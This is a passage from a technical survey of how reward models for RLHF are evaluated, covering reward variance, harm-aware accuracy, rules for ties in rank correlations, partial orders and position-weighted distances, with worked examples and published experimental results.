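It follows that training with a reward that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets most pairs wrong. In the proof, the faster reward puts one good output far above the rest and ranks everything else backward. With the five replies, this would be the ordering AEDCB, which has a pairwise accuracy of 40%. With the vast number of replies a language model can give, the accuracy would be close to zero. Training is still fast as long as the starting policy produces the good output often enough. A further theorem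 shows that which of two rewards is better for training can depend on the starting policy.

Razin and colleagues argue that scaling up the rewards does not solve the problem of low variance. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 makes the variance 10,000 times larger, but training estimates its direction from a limited sample of outputs, so the multiplication also increases the noise in that estimate. Rescaling did not change the pattern of results in their preliminary tests.

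In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the target. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. These five ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. They made a sixth by dividing the target's rewards by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which leaves every ranking correct. Yet training on the sixth raised the target reward more slowly than training on less accurate models did.

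This result counts against pairwise accuracy more than against distances that compare values. If we subtract each prompt's average and the two halves of the prompts vary equally, the sixth reward is at a Pearson distance of about 0.38 from the target, large enough to be a clear warning. Another result is harder for defenders of distances to explain. Early in training, training on one of the fitted reward models raised the target reward faster than training on the target itself. The target's reward variance was 0.26, while the fitted models' variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The advantage was temporary, since with longer training on a fitted model the target reward leveled off sooner and could fall.

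Razin and colleagues also measured how several properties of the six rewards correlated with the increase in target reward after one epoch of training. They repeated the experiment with a smaller model in three settings.

| Property | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B, different target | Pythia-1B, first tuned on the reward models' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
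| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's outputs | −0.51 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

Six rewards are very few for a correlation, and the researchers designed one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which lowers the figures for accuracy. They acknowledge that accuracy is not always negatively related to results. Variance alone was a good predictor only in the first setting, while the average of variance and accuracy did best in all four. The table therefore supports adding variance to accuracy rather than replacing accuracy with it.

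The theorem about changing the starting policy also held up with publicly available reward models. Of the four that Razin and colleagues tried, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the most accurate on the dataset. It produced the largest gain in target reward of the four (0.320) for a version of Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers had tuned themselves, but the smallest (0.097) for Meta's instruction-tuned version. The algorithm may matter too. When the researchers switched from RLOO to GRPO, another policy-gradient method, the same reward model fell from first to last on the version they had tuned, although the four gains were then too close to rank with confidence.

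### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance describes a whole reward function. Shang and colleagues ask what each individual error does to training, and sort errors into five types.

| Error in the learned reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Benign | The output loses probability anyway |
| A wrong score for an output the policy almost never gives | Benign | Its influence is in proportion to its probability |
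| A low score for a likely output of middling value | Beneficial | The policy doesn't get stuck on it |
| A score above the best output's for a bad output | Harmful | Training leads to the bad output |
| A middling score for a likely but bad output | Harmful | The policy gets stuck on it for a while |

The first type is not benign if the underrated output is the best one.

The ordering Q, which reverses D and E, shows that the type of error depends on the policy. Suppose Q's reward gives A, B, C, E and D the values 10, 6, 5, 4 and 0. A policy that gives all five replies equally often has an average reward of 5. D and E both score below that, so the error is benign. A weaker policy might give D and E 45% of the time each and split the remaining 10% equally among the others. Its average reward is 2.5, so E now scores above average. Because of the reversal, training at first raises the logit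 of E, a worthless reply, 2.7 times as fast as A's.

The beneficial type is the most surprising. Shang and colleagues demonstrate it with five outputs: the best is worth 1, a middling one is worth 0.8, and three bad ones are worth −1. The policy initially gives the middling output half of the time. They compare training on these values with training on an altered reward that scores the middling output −1. The table shows each logit's initial rate of change, calculated from the formula, when the best output starts with a probability of 5%.

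| Output | Starting probability | Target reward | Change in logit | Altered reward | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Middling | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the target reward, the middling output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best output's, because the policy produces it ten times as often. Probabilities depend on the logits' relative sizes, so the best output becomes less likely even as its logit rises. As the middling output takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best output is then only 0.2 above the average and has very little probability, so training stalls. Under the altered reward, only the best output is above average, and training moves the policy directly toward it. The altered reward therefore trains the policy better, even though its Pearson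 distance from the target is 0.41.

The initial reward variance is 0.82 under the target and 0.19 under the altered reward, so low variance at the start does not explain the stall. An evaluator using Razin and colleagues' measure would pick the slower teacher. The variance collapses later, once the policy produces almost nothing but the middling output.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. If p is its starting probability, the time needed is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) under the target and at most proportional to 1/p under the altered reward. The exponents are nearly equal, so the guaranteed delay is small in relative terms. Making p a million times smaller increases the ratio between the two bounds only about threefold, though the actual delay could be much longer.

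The theorem also assumes that the logits move independently, which they don't in a language model. If the network represents the middling and best outputs in similar ways, making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Shang and colleagues show that the middling output may then need a fair score for training to reach the best one at all. An evaluator would have to know how the network represents two outputs to decide whether underrating one is helpful.

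Errors on rare outputs are guaranteed to stay benign only for a limited amount of training, because the starting probability that the guarantee requires shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The strange output in the earlier example of Goodhart's law was also rare, yet strong optimization ended up selecting it every time.

A test on a real language model supports the idea that partial success can keep a model from learning the full task. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in the same reply: start with a verb, and begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When they gave half credit for each instruction, the model learned only the easier one. When they rewarded only replies that followed both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Both reward methods worked for another pair of instructions, which the model followed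 about equally often at the start of training.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Evaluators rarely know the target values, so they can't sort every error into the five types. They can, however, check whether a reply scores below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues use this to define harm-aware accuracy. A test example has a prompt, a preferred reply and one or more rejected replies, and it counts as correct if

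highest score of any rejected reply < the larger of (score of the preferred reply, V)

V is the average learned reward of the policy's replies to a prompt, estimated from ten samples. The measure counts a wrong ranking as correct if all the rejected replies score below V. It can never be lower than plain accuracy. A weighted version gives more weight to examples whose replies the policy is likely to produce.

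To test the measure, the researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, again with ArmoRM as the target. They checked whether more accurate reward models produced larger gains. Harm-aware accuracy was usually the better predictor, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting by probability did not help consistently. The results were similar with a second dataset, with a different target, and with a GPT model as the judge.

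Readers can use the published results to calculate the rank correlations for each language model and how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by choosing the highest-scoring reward model.

| Language model | Correlation, plain | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, plain | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
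| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be clearly different from zero, and none of these does. There is also little evidence for the improvement in the choice of reward model. Plain accuracy and harm-aware accuracy led to different choices in three cases, always between the same two reward models. The one that harm-aware accuracy favored each time was the best of the 13 for both Llama models but one of the worst for OLMo. The correction changed almost nothing for Qwen, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, probably because its own replies scored so low that hardly any reply in the test set fell below their average.

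One reward model in the test, internlm2-1_8b-reward, provides better evidence for the general view than the correlations do. Its plain accuracy of 83% was the sixth highest. It produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models for OLMo, and a GPT judge preferred the trained OLMo to its starting version in 63% of comparisons. But it made Llama-3.2-1B so much worse that the judge preferred the trained version in only 0.9% of comparisons. A distance gives this reward model a single number, which could not have predicted both results.

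Harm-aware accuracy was no warning either, at 85.0% for Llama-3.2-1B and 85.4% for OLMo. The evidence that results depend on the policy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that harm-aware accuracy measures this dependence well. Shang and colleagues describe reliable evaluation as an open problem and suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the target for any version of accuracy to work well.

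### Costs

A score that includes the trained policy is not a distance. Swapping the learned reward and the target can change it, because V comes from the learned reward alone. It also doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so evaluators can no longer rely on a stand-in for the true reward. Unlike STARC, it doesn't come with a bound on worst-case regret.

Including the trained policy also makes the score less informative about whether a reward model has learned the right values. Suppose the correct order is ABCDE, and a policy already gives reply A 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly. A learned reward that orders the replies AEDCB, with values 10, 6, 5, 4 and 0, reverses six of the ten pairs. But the policy's average reward is about 9.4, so B, C, D and E all score below it, and harm-aware accuracy is 100%. That is a reasonable forecast of training, since the policy will keep giving A,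 but a badly wrong description of what the reward model has learned. If A becomes unavailable, the learned reward will favor E, the worst reply.

Beneficial errors have the same drawback, because they help with only one use of the reward. Razin and colleagues prove that in best-of-n, a reward that ranks every output correctly is always optimal. In the example with five outputs, four draws from the starting policy miss the best output 81% of the time. Best-of-n with the target reward would then select the middling output, worth 0.8, whenever it was among the four. The altered reward gives that output the same score as the bad ones, so the choice among them would be random. A developer who uses a reward model for several purposes has good reason to want an accurate one, even if another would train the current policy faster.

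The most practical objection is that evaluators have to recalculate the score for every policy. Shang and colleagues reply that the score should depend on the policy, because a reward model's usefulness varies with the policy, and that the extra work is small compared with training. In their experiment, scoring needed 5,000 samples per language model (ten replies to each of 500 prompts), which the researchers could reuse for all 13 reward models. A single training run needed about 78,000 samples.

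The policy also changes during training, so a score calculated at the start can go out of date. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a related method for predicting how a change to a reward model will affect reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer draws about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, scores them with the old and new reward models, and checks whether a behavior such as flattery tends to occur in the responses whose scores went up. The developer repeats these steps at later checkpoints, because the relationship between the behavior and the score change can weaken or change sign as the policy changes.

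Including the trained policy in the score is easy for a developer with one policy to train. It is harder for the organizers of a public benchmark, because many developers will use the same reward model on policies that the organizers have never seen and can't sample from.

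## What ties and missing comparisons should cost

The orderings compared so far have mostly been strict, with one option above the other in every pair. Human data often contain ties and pairs that nobody compared. Measures that give the same score on strict orderings can give different scores in these cases. With a single tie, for example, a learned ordering can get a perfect score on one coefficient and 0.9 on another.

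### Four meanings of a tie

Suppose a dataset records replies B and C as tied. They might differ only in wording, so nobody has a reason to prefer either. One might be better, but by too little for the annotators to detect. Half of the annotators might prefer B and the other half C. Or perhaps nobody compared them.

All four cases can end up as 0. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano, 2014) describes the matrix that Maurice Kendall used for rankings. Its entry for a pair is 1 if the first option ranks ahead, −1 if it ranks behind, and 0 if the two are tied. Averaging the entries of annotators who split evenly also gives 0. When analysts pool rankings, an option that someone left unranked by convention adds nothing to the total, which has the same effect as a 0.

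More annotators don't always settle which case applies. If B and C have target values of 6 and 5, each annotator has a 73% chance of choosing B, but four annotators would split evenly about 23% of the time. Coarse scoring also produces ties. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) reports that one metric gave both system outputs the same score in 74.9% of comparisons on average, and another did so in 49.7%. It treats these ties as a sign of limited resolution, not of equal quality.

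Christiano and colleagues recorded ties but discarded pairs that contractors declined to compare. Discarding pairs can bias the measured accuracy unless the missing pairs resemble the rest, and people probably skip the hard ones. If annotators skip 30% of pairs, a reward model that ranks 80% of the judged pairs correctly but would rank only 55% of the skipped pairs correctly has an accuracy of 72.5% over all pairs.

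Kendall assumed that tied options have a true order that the judge couldn't see. Gazeel's bachelor's thesis, *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties* (2025), contrasts this with two juries at a skating competition. If one jury gives two skaters the same points, it is judging them equal, so a jury that gives them different points disagrees with it.

### The Kemeny distance

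Kemeny's distance takes ties as judgments. It adds 2 for each reversed pair, 1 for each pair tied in only one ordering, and 0 for each pair that both orderings treat alike. In terms of Kendall's matrices, with entries a and b for the two orderings, it is

d = ½ Σ |a_ij − b_ij|, over all i and j

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction, and the ½ corrects for this. On strict orderings, the Kemeny distance is twice the Kendall tau distance.

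Amodio and colleagues report that this is the only distance for orderings with ties that satisfies Kemeny's axioms, including the one about rearranged blocks. When ties are allowed, a tie between A and B lies between the strict orders AB and BA. Relabeling the items doesn't change distances, so the tie is equally far from both. By additivity, the distance from AB to BA is the sum of those two equal distances, so a reversal must count exactly twice as much as a tie in one ordering.

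As with strict orderings, the result depends largely on additivity. Gazeel drops that assumption and requires only that the distance be a metric, that it be a sum over pairs, and that a reversed pair add at least as much to it as a pair tied in only one ordering. If a reversal adds 2, such a tie can add anything from 1 to 2. To choose a value, Gazeel requires the average correlation between two random orderings to be zero. The value that achieves this falls from 1.25 toward 1 as lists grow from two to seven options, so Gazeel uses 1, which is Kemeny's value.

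Gazeel extrapolated this limit from the short lists, but a short calculation confirms it. If a random ordering ties a given pair with probability t, the required cost is

1 + t / (2(1 − t))

With two options, three orderings are possible and one is a tie, so t is 1/3 and the penalty is 1.25. As lists get longer, t approaches zero and the penalty approaches 1. But real data can have many ties however long the list is. If each ordering independently ties half of its pairs, the same requirement gives a penalty of 1.5. Gazeel's argument therefore supports Kemeny's value only where ties are rare.

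Fagin and colleagues leave the choice open. Their distance adds 1 for a reversed pair and an adjustable penalty p for a pair tied in only one ordering. Going from AB to BA by way of a tie costs 2p, and the direct distance is 1, so the triangle inequality fails if p is below 0.5. Any p from 0.5 to 1 gives a metric. At 0.5 the result is half the Kemeny distance, and at 1 a tie costs as much as a reversal. (Values above 1 also satisfy the inequality, but they would make it worse to call two options equal than to rank them backward.)

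### Coefficients

Several correlation coefficients extend tau to orderings with ties. In the formulas below, C is the number of pairs in the same order, D the number of reversed pairs, T₁ the number tied only in the target, T₂ the number tied only in the learned ordering, T₁₂ the number tied in both, and N the total number of pairs.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Kemeny distance | 2D + T₁ + T₂ |
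| Fagin and colleagues' distance | D + p(T₁ + T₂) |
| Tau-a | (C − D) / N |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)) |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | (C − D) / (C + D) |
| Emond and Mason's tau-x | (C − D + T₁₂) / N |

Muslimani and colleagues use the tau-b coefficient to compare trajectories. Tau-x is a linear rescaling of the Kemeny distance d, equal to 1 − d/N.

Suppose the target ordering is ABCDE and a learned reward ties B with C, giving A(BC)DE. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and one is tied.

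| Measure | Target ABCDE, learned A(BC)DE | Target ABCDE, learned (ABCDE) | Both A(BC)DE | Target A(BC)DE, learned ED(BC)A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny distance | 1 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Fagin and colleagues' distance | p | 10p | 0 | 9 |
| Tau-a | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Tau-b | 0.95 | undefined | 1 | −1 |
| Gamma | 1 | undefined | 1 | −1 |
| Tau-x | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |

Tau-a suits ties that hide an unknown order, because it is the average of ordinary tau over every way of breaking them. Breaking the tie between B and C by putting B first gives 1, and putting C first gives 0.8, so tau-a is 0.9. However, tau-a can't give 1 to two identical orderings that contain a tie. Tau-x does, which is right if the tie is a judgment that the items are equal, but it can't give −1 to opposite orderings that share a tie. Gazeel accepts this as a shortcoming, though it is hard to call it an error, since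 the two orderings do agree about B and C.

The second column shows what happens when the learned reward gives every reply the same score. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, writes tau-b as a product of two orderings divided by their lengths, where an ordering with fewer ties has a greater length. An ordering that ties everything has length zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero. Gamma also fails, because it has no untied pairs to count.

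If a reward ties every pair of replies, its pairwise accuracy depends on the convention for ties. It is 0% if a tie counts as an error, 50% if a tie gets half credit, and 100% if the program checks only whether the preferred reply scores *at least* as high as the rejected one.

### When tying pays

A developer can exploit these rules by rounding a learned reward's scores, which ties replies with nearly equal scores. For example, S orders the replies CBAED and reverses four pairs. Tying its top three replies and its bottom two gives (ABC)(DE), which has six pairs in the right order and none reversed.

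| Measure | S | S after tying |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny distance | 8 | 4 |
| Tau-a and tau-x | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Tau-b | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Gamma | 0.2 | 1 |
| Accuracy, ties count as errors | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy, half credit for ties | 60% | 80% |

Some of this improvement is justified, because an assistant that gives S's top reply, C, loses 5 points of target value, while one that picks at random from A, B and C loses only 3 on average. But a gamma of 1 is far too high. The ordering (ABCD)E also gets a gamma of 1, though it only separates the worthless reply from the others.

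Whether tying a pair raises a reward model's expected score depends on the measure and on how likely the model is to rank that pair correctly. Suppose the target has no ties, there are many pairs, and the model ranks 80% of them correctly. Gamma leaves tied pairs out of the calculation, so tying a pair raises the expected score if the model is less than 80% likely to rank it correctly. Under tau-b the threshold is about 65%. Under tau-a, tau-x, the Kemeny distance and accuracy with half credit for ties, it is 50%, so tying helps only when the model does worse than chance on a pair. If ties count as errors, tying never helps, and breaking every tie by coin toss raises the expected score.

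For Fagin and colleagues' distance, the threshold is 1 − p, so a penalty of 0.3 would reward tying every pair on which the model's confidence was below 70%. Requiring p to be at least 0.5 preserves the triangle inequality, but it also has a practical use, because any lower value rewards a developer for hiding the model's less confident predictions by reporting ties.

These thresholds change when the target has ties. A reward model with finely graded scores almost never gives two replies exactly the same score, so the Kemeny distance adds 1 for nearly every tie in the target. Rounding the model's scores can then reduce the distance, even where the model ranks pairs better than chance.

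### Evidence from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have dealt with this problem for years. They judge automatic metrics by comparing the metrics' scores for translations with human scores, much as evaluators judge reward models. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found in *Ties Matter* that human experts gave the same score to 53% of the pairs of English-to-German translations in a 2022 competition, mostly because both translations had no errors. Some automatic metrics almost never produced ties, while others, including one that asks GPT-4 for a rating, tied most pairs.

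The choice of rule rearranged the leaderboard. The table gives ranks among 18 entries, one of which is a dummy metric that ties everything.

| Metric | Pairs tied | Rank by tau-b | Rank if a metric's ties count as reversals | Rank by calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 1 | 15 | 6 |
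| Dummy metric | 100% | 17 | 18 | 18 |

Tau-b favored the metrics with many ties partly because it is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score. The organizers left such sentences out of their averages, so a metric that tied all the translations of a difficult sentence wasn't scored on it. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher, 0.296 to 0.281. Deutsch and colleagues also showed that sorting Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width bins made its tau-b much higher. Replacing each undefined value with 0 would keep these sentences in the average, but it would penalize a metric for tying translations that the experts had tied too.

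Counting ties as reversals has the opposite fault. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random raised its score from −0.459 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information about quality.

Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that counts a pair as correct if the metric and the experts order it the same way or both tie it:

accuracy = (C + T₁₂) / N

In their example, experts score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first metric puts one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, and the second gives different scores to the six pairs that the experts tied. Gamma, whose formula the competition's organizers used in 2013, is 0.78 for the first metric and 1 for the second. The new accuracy is 93% for the first and 60% for the second.

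To be fair to metrics with finely graded scores, they add tie calibration. It treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and picks the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy on the test data. This sets a minimum accuracy, because a large enough threshold ties every pair. On the English-to-German data, the dummy metric scored 53.4% and the best metric only 60.5%. The metric REUSE, which ranked pairs slightly worse than chance by tau-b, also scored 53.4%. Thresholds didn't carry over well between two years of Chinese-to-English data, in which 23% and 41% of pairs were tied. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites later work that found tie calibration unreliable.

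A threshold can also produce a set of comparisons that isn't an ordering. With the target values of the five replies and a threshold of 1.5, B ties with C and C ties with D, but B beats D. We can still count the pairs, but no ranking of the replies has this pattern.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, object that the new accuracy still ignores the size of differences. They tested it on a second and third round of human scores, which ought to agree with the first round better than any automatic metric does. On English-to-German data, the accuracy measure ranked these two rounds only fifth and eighth. Their alternative calculates the Pearson correlation between the metric's score differences and the human score differences for every pair of translations of a sentence. It ranked the two rounds first and second. It treats a tie as a difference of zero, close to a difference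 of 0.1, so it needs no threshold. However, a single extreme score can distort the result, which is much less of a problem for pair counts.

This seems like the better way to treat small differences if the target has trustworthy values. But many preference datasets record only which reply won, so anyone using them still has to choose a tie rule.

### Reward-model benchmarks

Reward-model benchmarks use different rules for ties. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes 16,038 human votes between pairs of chatbot replies. Its accuracy calculation excludes every pair that the voter called a tie. Another part of the benchmark uses questions with checkable answers and always pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, so it never compares two equally good answers.

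Leaving out ties avoids guessing what voters meant by them, but a reward model can then score two equally good replies far apart without penalty. In training, that gap would push the policy toward one of them for no good reason.

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), tests for this. One of its six parts, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two checks. The first is whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. The second is whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 4.8 and a wrong answer 1. It passes both checks, because the margin of 3.8 is larger than the gap of 0.2. If it gives them 9, 4 and 3, it passes the first and fails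 the second.

This rule doesn't require exact ties, so it needs no threshold and works for finely graded scores. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the result. A model can't pass by tying everything, since the correct answers must score higher than the incorrect ones. The drawback is that someone has to establish which answers are equally good, which is easy for colors of the rainbow and much harder for two pieces of advice.

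The results suggest that separating good replies from bad ones is a different skill from treating good replies alike. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 96.6 on the benchmark's test of whether replies stay on topic, but 67.4 on Ties.

In the other five parts, a reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four. Malik and colleagues also test chatbots as judges. In one setup, the judge rates each reply from 1 to 10 and often gives several replies the same rating. A correct reply earns half a point if it shares the top rating with one other reply, a third if it shares it with two, and a quarter if it shares it with three. Random tie-breaking would give the same scores on average, so a judge's developer can't expect to gain by adding ties or by breaking them at random.

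### Partial orders

A comparison can also be missing because the preferences themselves don't settle it. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) studies conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which are sets of conditional rules such as preferring red wine to white if the meal is meat. Each rule compares outcomes that differ in only one feature. Chains of rules settle many other comparisons, but usually not all.

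Suppose Ann prefers meat to fish and red wine to white, whatever else is served. Meat with red wine is then the best meal and fish with white the worst. Her rules don't rank meat with white against fish with red, so these two meals are incomparable, which is different from being tied. If they were tied, any meal better than one would also be better than the other. But if Ann also likes dessert, she prefers meat with white and dessert to meat with white alone, and her rules still don't rank the meal with dessert against fish with red.

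Loreggia and colleagues extend the Kendall tau distance to such cases with Fagin and colleagues' penalty. A reversed pair adds 1 to the total, a pair that only one person's rules order adds p, and a pair that neither person's rules order adds nothing. They require p to be at least 0.5 and less than 1, and divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one person's rules order.

Suppose Ben also prefers meat to fish, but likes red wine with meat and white with fish. His rules put the four meals in a strict order: meat with red, meat with white, fish with white, fish with red. He and Ann disagree about which wine goes with fish, and that counts as 1. His rules also settle the comparison that hers leave open, and that counts as p. With p = 0.5, the distance is 1.5 / 6, or 0.25.

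The number of outcomes doubles with each yes-or-no feature, and Loreggia and colleagues show that no fast method can check even whether the distance is zero unless P = NP. They propose two approximations that work from the rules without listing the outcomes. For networks with nine features, the full calculation took about 33 seconds per pair of networks, and the approximations took 27 milliseconds. In roughly 9% and 13% of cases on randomly generated networks, the two approximations differed from the full distance on which of two networks was closer to a third network. One approximation fills in every open comparison by considering the features in a fixed order, so it can count a disagreement on a pair of outcomes that neither person's rules settle.

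They also propose using the distance to check someone's preferences against ethical priorities, laws or business rules. In their example, an organization compares a hiring committee's preferences over candidates with guidelines on gender and minority diversity. A large distance would indicate a conflict, and the priorities should override the preferences where the two conflict.

The penalty for unsettled pairs makes this use doubtful. Suppose a code of conduct covers 20 actions with ten rules, each ranking one action above another, and no action appears in two rules. The code settles 10 of the 190 pairs. A committee that ranks all 20 actions and follows every rule is at distance 180 × 0.5 / 190, or 0.47, from the code. A committee that breaks every rule is at distance (10 + 90) / 190, or 0.53. Almost all of the distance comes from pairs the code doesn't settle, and the difference between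 following every rule and breaking every rule is only 10 / 190, or about 0.05.

For this purpose, an evaluator would do better to count only the pairs that the code settles and report the share that the committee reverses, which is 0% for the first committee and 100% for the second. A compliance check should treat the code and the committee differently, since a committee may have preferences about matters that the code leaves open. This asymmetry means that the share is not a metric.

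## Whether some disagreements should weigh more than others

Orderings P and Q match the target except that P swaps the two best replies and Q swaps the two worst. They are equally far from the target by reversed pairs, footrule and Spearman's rho. But an assistant that always gives its top-ranked reply would give the target's second-best reply under P and its best reply under Q, so the assistant's developer needs a measure that gives P and Q different distances from the target.

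P's error is at the top of the list, which is one reason to penalize it more. Evaluators also weight disagreements by how far apart the options are in value, or by how dissimilar they are. These reasons lead to different formulas and can conflict. A and B differ by 4 points of target value, and so do D and E, so a measure based on value gaps still scores P and Q equally.

### Position

Kemeny's additivity axiom rules out position weights because it forces all swaps of neighboring options to add the same distance. Farnoud and colleagues weaken the axiom so that, when two orderings disagree on more than one pair, distances must add up through at least one ordering between them rather than through all of them. They also allow some swaps to add no distance, and keep the rule that relabeling the options doesn't change the distances.

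They prove that the distances meeting these conditions are exactly the weighted Kendall distances. Each swap of neighbors has a weight that depends on its place in the list, and the distance between two orderings is the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one into the other. In their example, the weight is 1 for swapping the top two places and falls by 10% with each place down. P is then at distance 1 from the target and Q at 0.9³, or about 0.73.

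The weighted top-difference distance helps explain what such a rate of decline means. Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024), in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, consider every menu, meaning every set of two or more options that might be available. The distance adds an amount for each menu from which the two orderings would pick different options, and this amount can depend on the size of the menu and the importance of the two options picked.

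Five replies form 26 menus of two or more. P's top choice differs from the target's on the 8 menus that contain both A and B, and Q's differs only on the menu of just D and E. If each menu counts as 1, the distances are 8 and 1. Weighted Kendall distance gives the same values when swaps of adjacent replies are weighted 8, 4, 2 and 1 from the top down. If only menus of two count, the distance is plain Kendall tau.

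Suppose each option is available with probability q, independently of the others. Swapping two adjacent options changes the system's choice only if both are available and nothing ranked above them is, so each place down the ranking multiplies the swap's weight by 1 − q. A decline of 10% per place suits a system in which each option is available one time in ten, and a decline of 50% suits one in which each is available half the time.

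Vigna weights the tau coefficient instead. Without ties, the formula is

weighted tau = (weight of pairs in the same order − weight of reversed pairs) / weight of all pairs

A pair's weight is 1/i + 1/j, where i and j are the ranks of its two options. The ten pairs weigh 9.13 in total. P reverses a pair that weighs 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and Q reverses one that weighs 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45, so the coefficient is 0.67 for P and 0.90 for Q.

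Vigna adds the two parts of the weight because multiplying them would give almost no weight to an exchange between the first and last options of a long list. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, 2026) multiply them instead, using 1/rank² for each part. They want to identify the best of many AI models, so they care little about the order of the rest.

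| Measure | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted Kendall distance, cost falling 10% per place | 1 | 0.73 | 3.44 | 3.53 |
| Menus with a different best reply, out of 26 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 17 |
| Vigna's weighted tau, using the target's ranks | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Weighted tau of Zouhar and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.99 | −0.75 | −0.47 |

Higher numbers mean closer agreement in the last two rows. All four weighted measures put Q closest to the target and P next. The two distances put R closer than S, because R gives the correct choice from every menu without A, but the two coefficients put S closer.

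R's score also depends on which list's ranks set the weights. When neither list is known to be right, Vigna calculates the coefficient once with each list's ranks and averages the results. R ranks A last, so R's own ranks give its errors little weight, and the average rises to 0.11. An evaluator who trusts the target should use only the target's ranks.

Vigna's evidence for position weights comes from ranking the four million pages of English Wikipedia by importance in several ways. PageRank and a count of incoming links produced nearly the same top 20, but their ordinary tau was only 0.75. Among pages with just one or two incoming links it was 0.31, so noise among obscure pages hid the agreement at the top. The weighted coefficient for the two full rankings was 0.95. The highest ordinary tau, 0.92, was between two measures whose top pages had nothing in common, and their weighted coefficient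 was only 0.28. One ranked an Iranian rural district first, and the other ranked the United States first.

Errors at the top of the ranking can also do more damage in training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives this for language models trained with a penalty on drifting from their starting policy, and concludes that ranking the high-quality outputs correctly is enough to guide training well. Some benchmarks therefore report a score that depends only on the top of the ranking. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports best-of-N accuracy alongside pairwise accuracy. Under best-of-N accuracy, a reward model passes an item only if it scores the preferred response above every alternative, so Q would pass and P, R and S would fail.

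The bottom of the list sometimes matters more than the top. If a developer uses the learned reward to block the worst reply, a reward that ranks replies as Q does will block D and let E through, while one that ranks them as P does will correctly block E. Farnoud and colleagues' distances can account for this too, by giving more weight to disagreements near the bottom.

### Value gaps

Position weights keep Kemeny's relabeling axiom but weaken additivity. Aveni and colleagues show that if we instead keep additivity and drop the relabeling axiom, the distance must be a sum of fixed penalties, one for each reversed pair. Each penalty can be any nonnegative number, so an evaluator can set it to the difference between the target values of the pair's two items.

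Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, use a measure of this kind, the weighted pairwise violation rate:

rate = sum of value gaps over reversed pairs / sum of value gaps over all pairs

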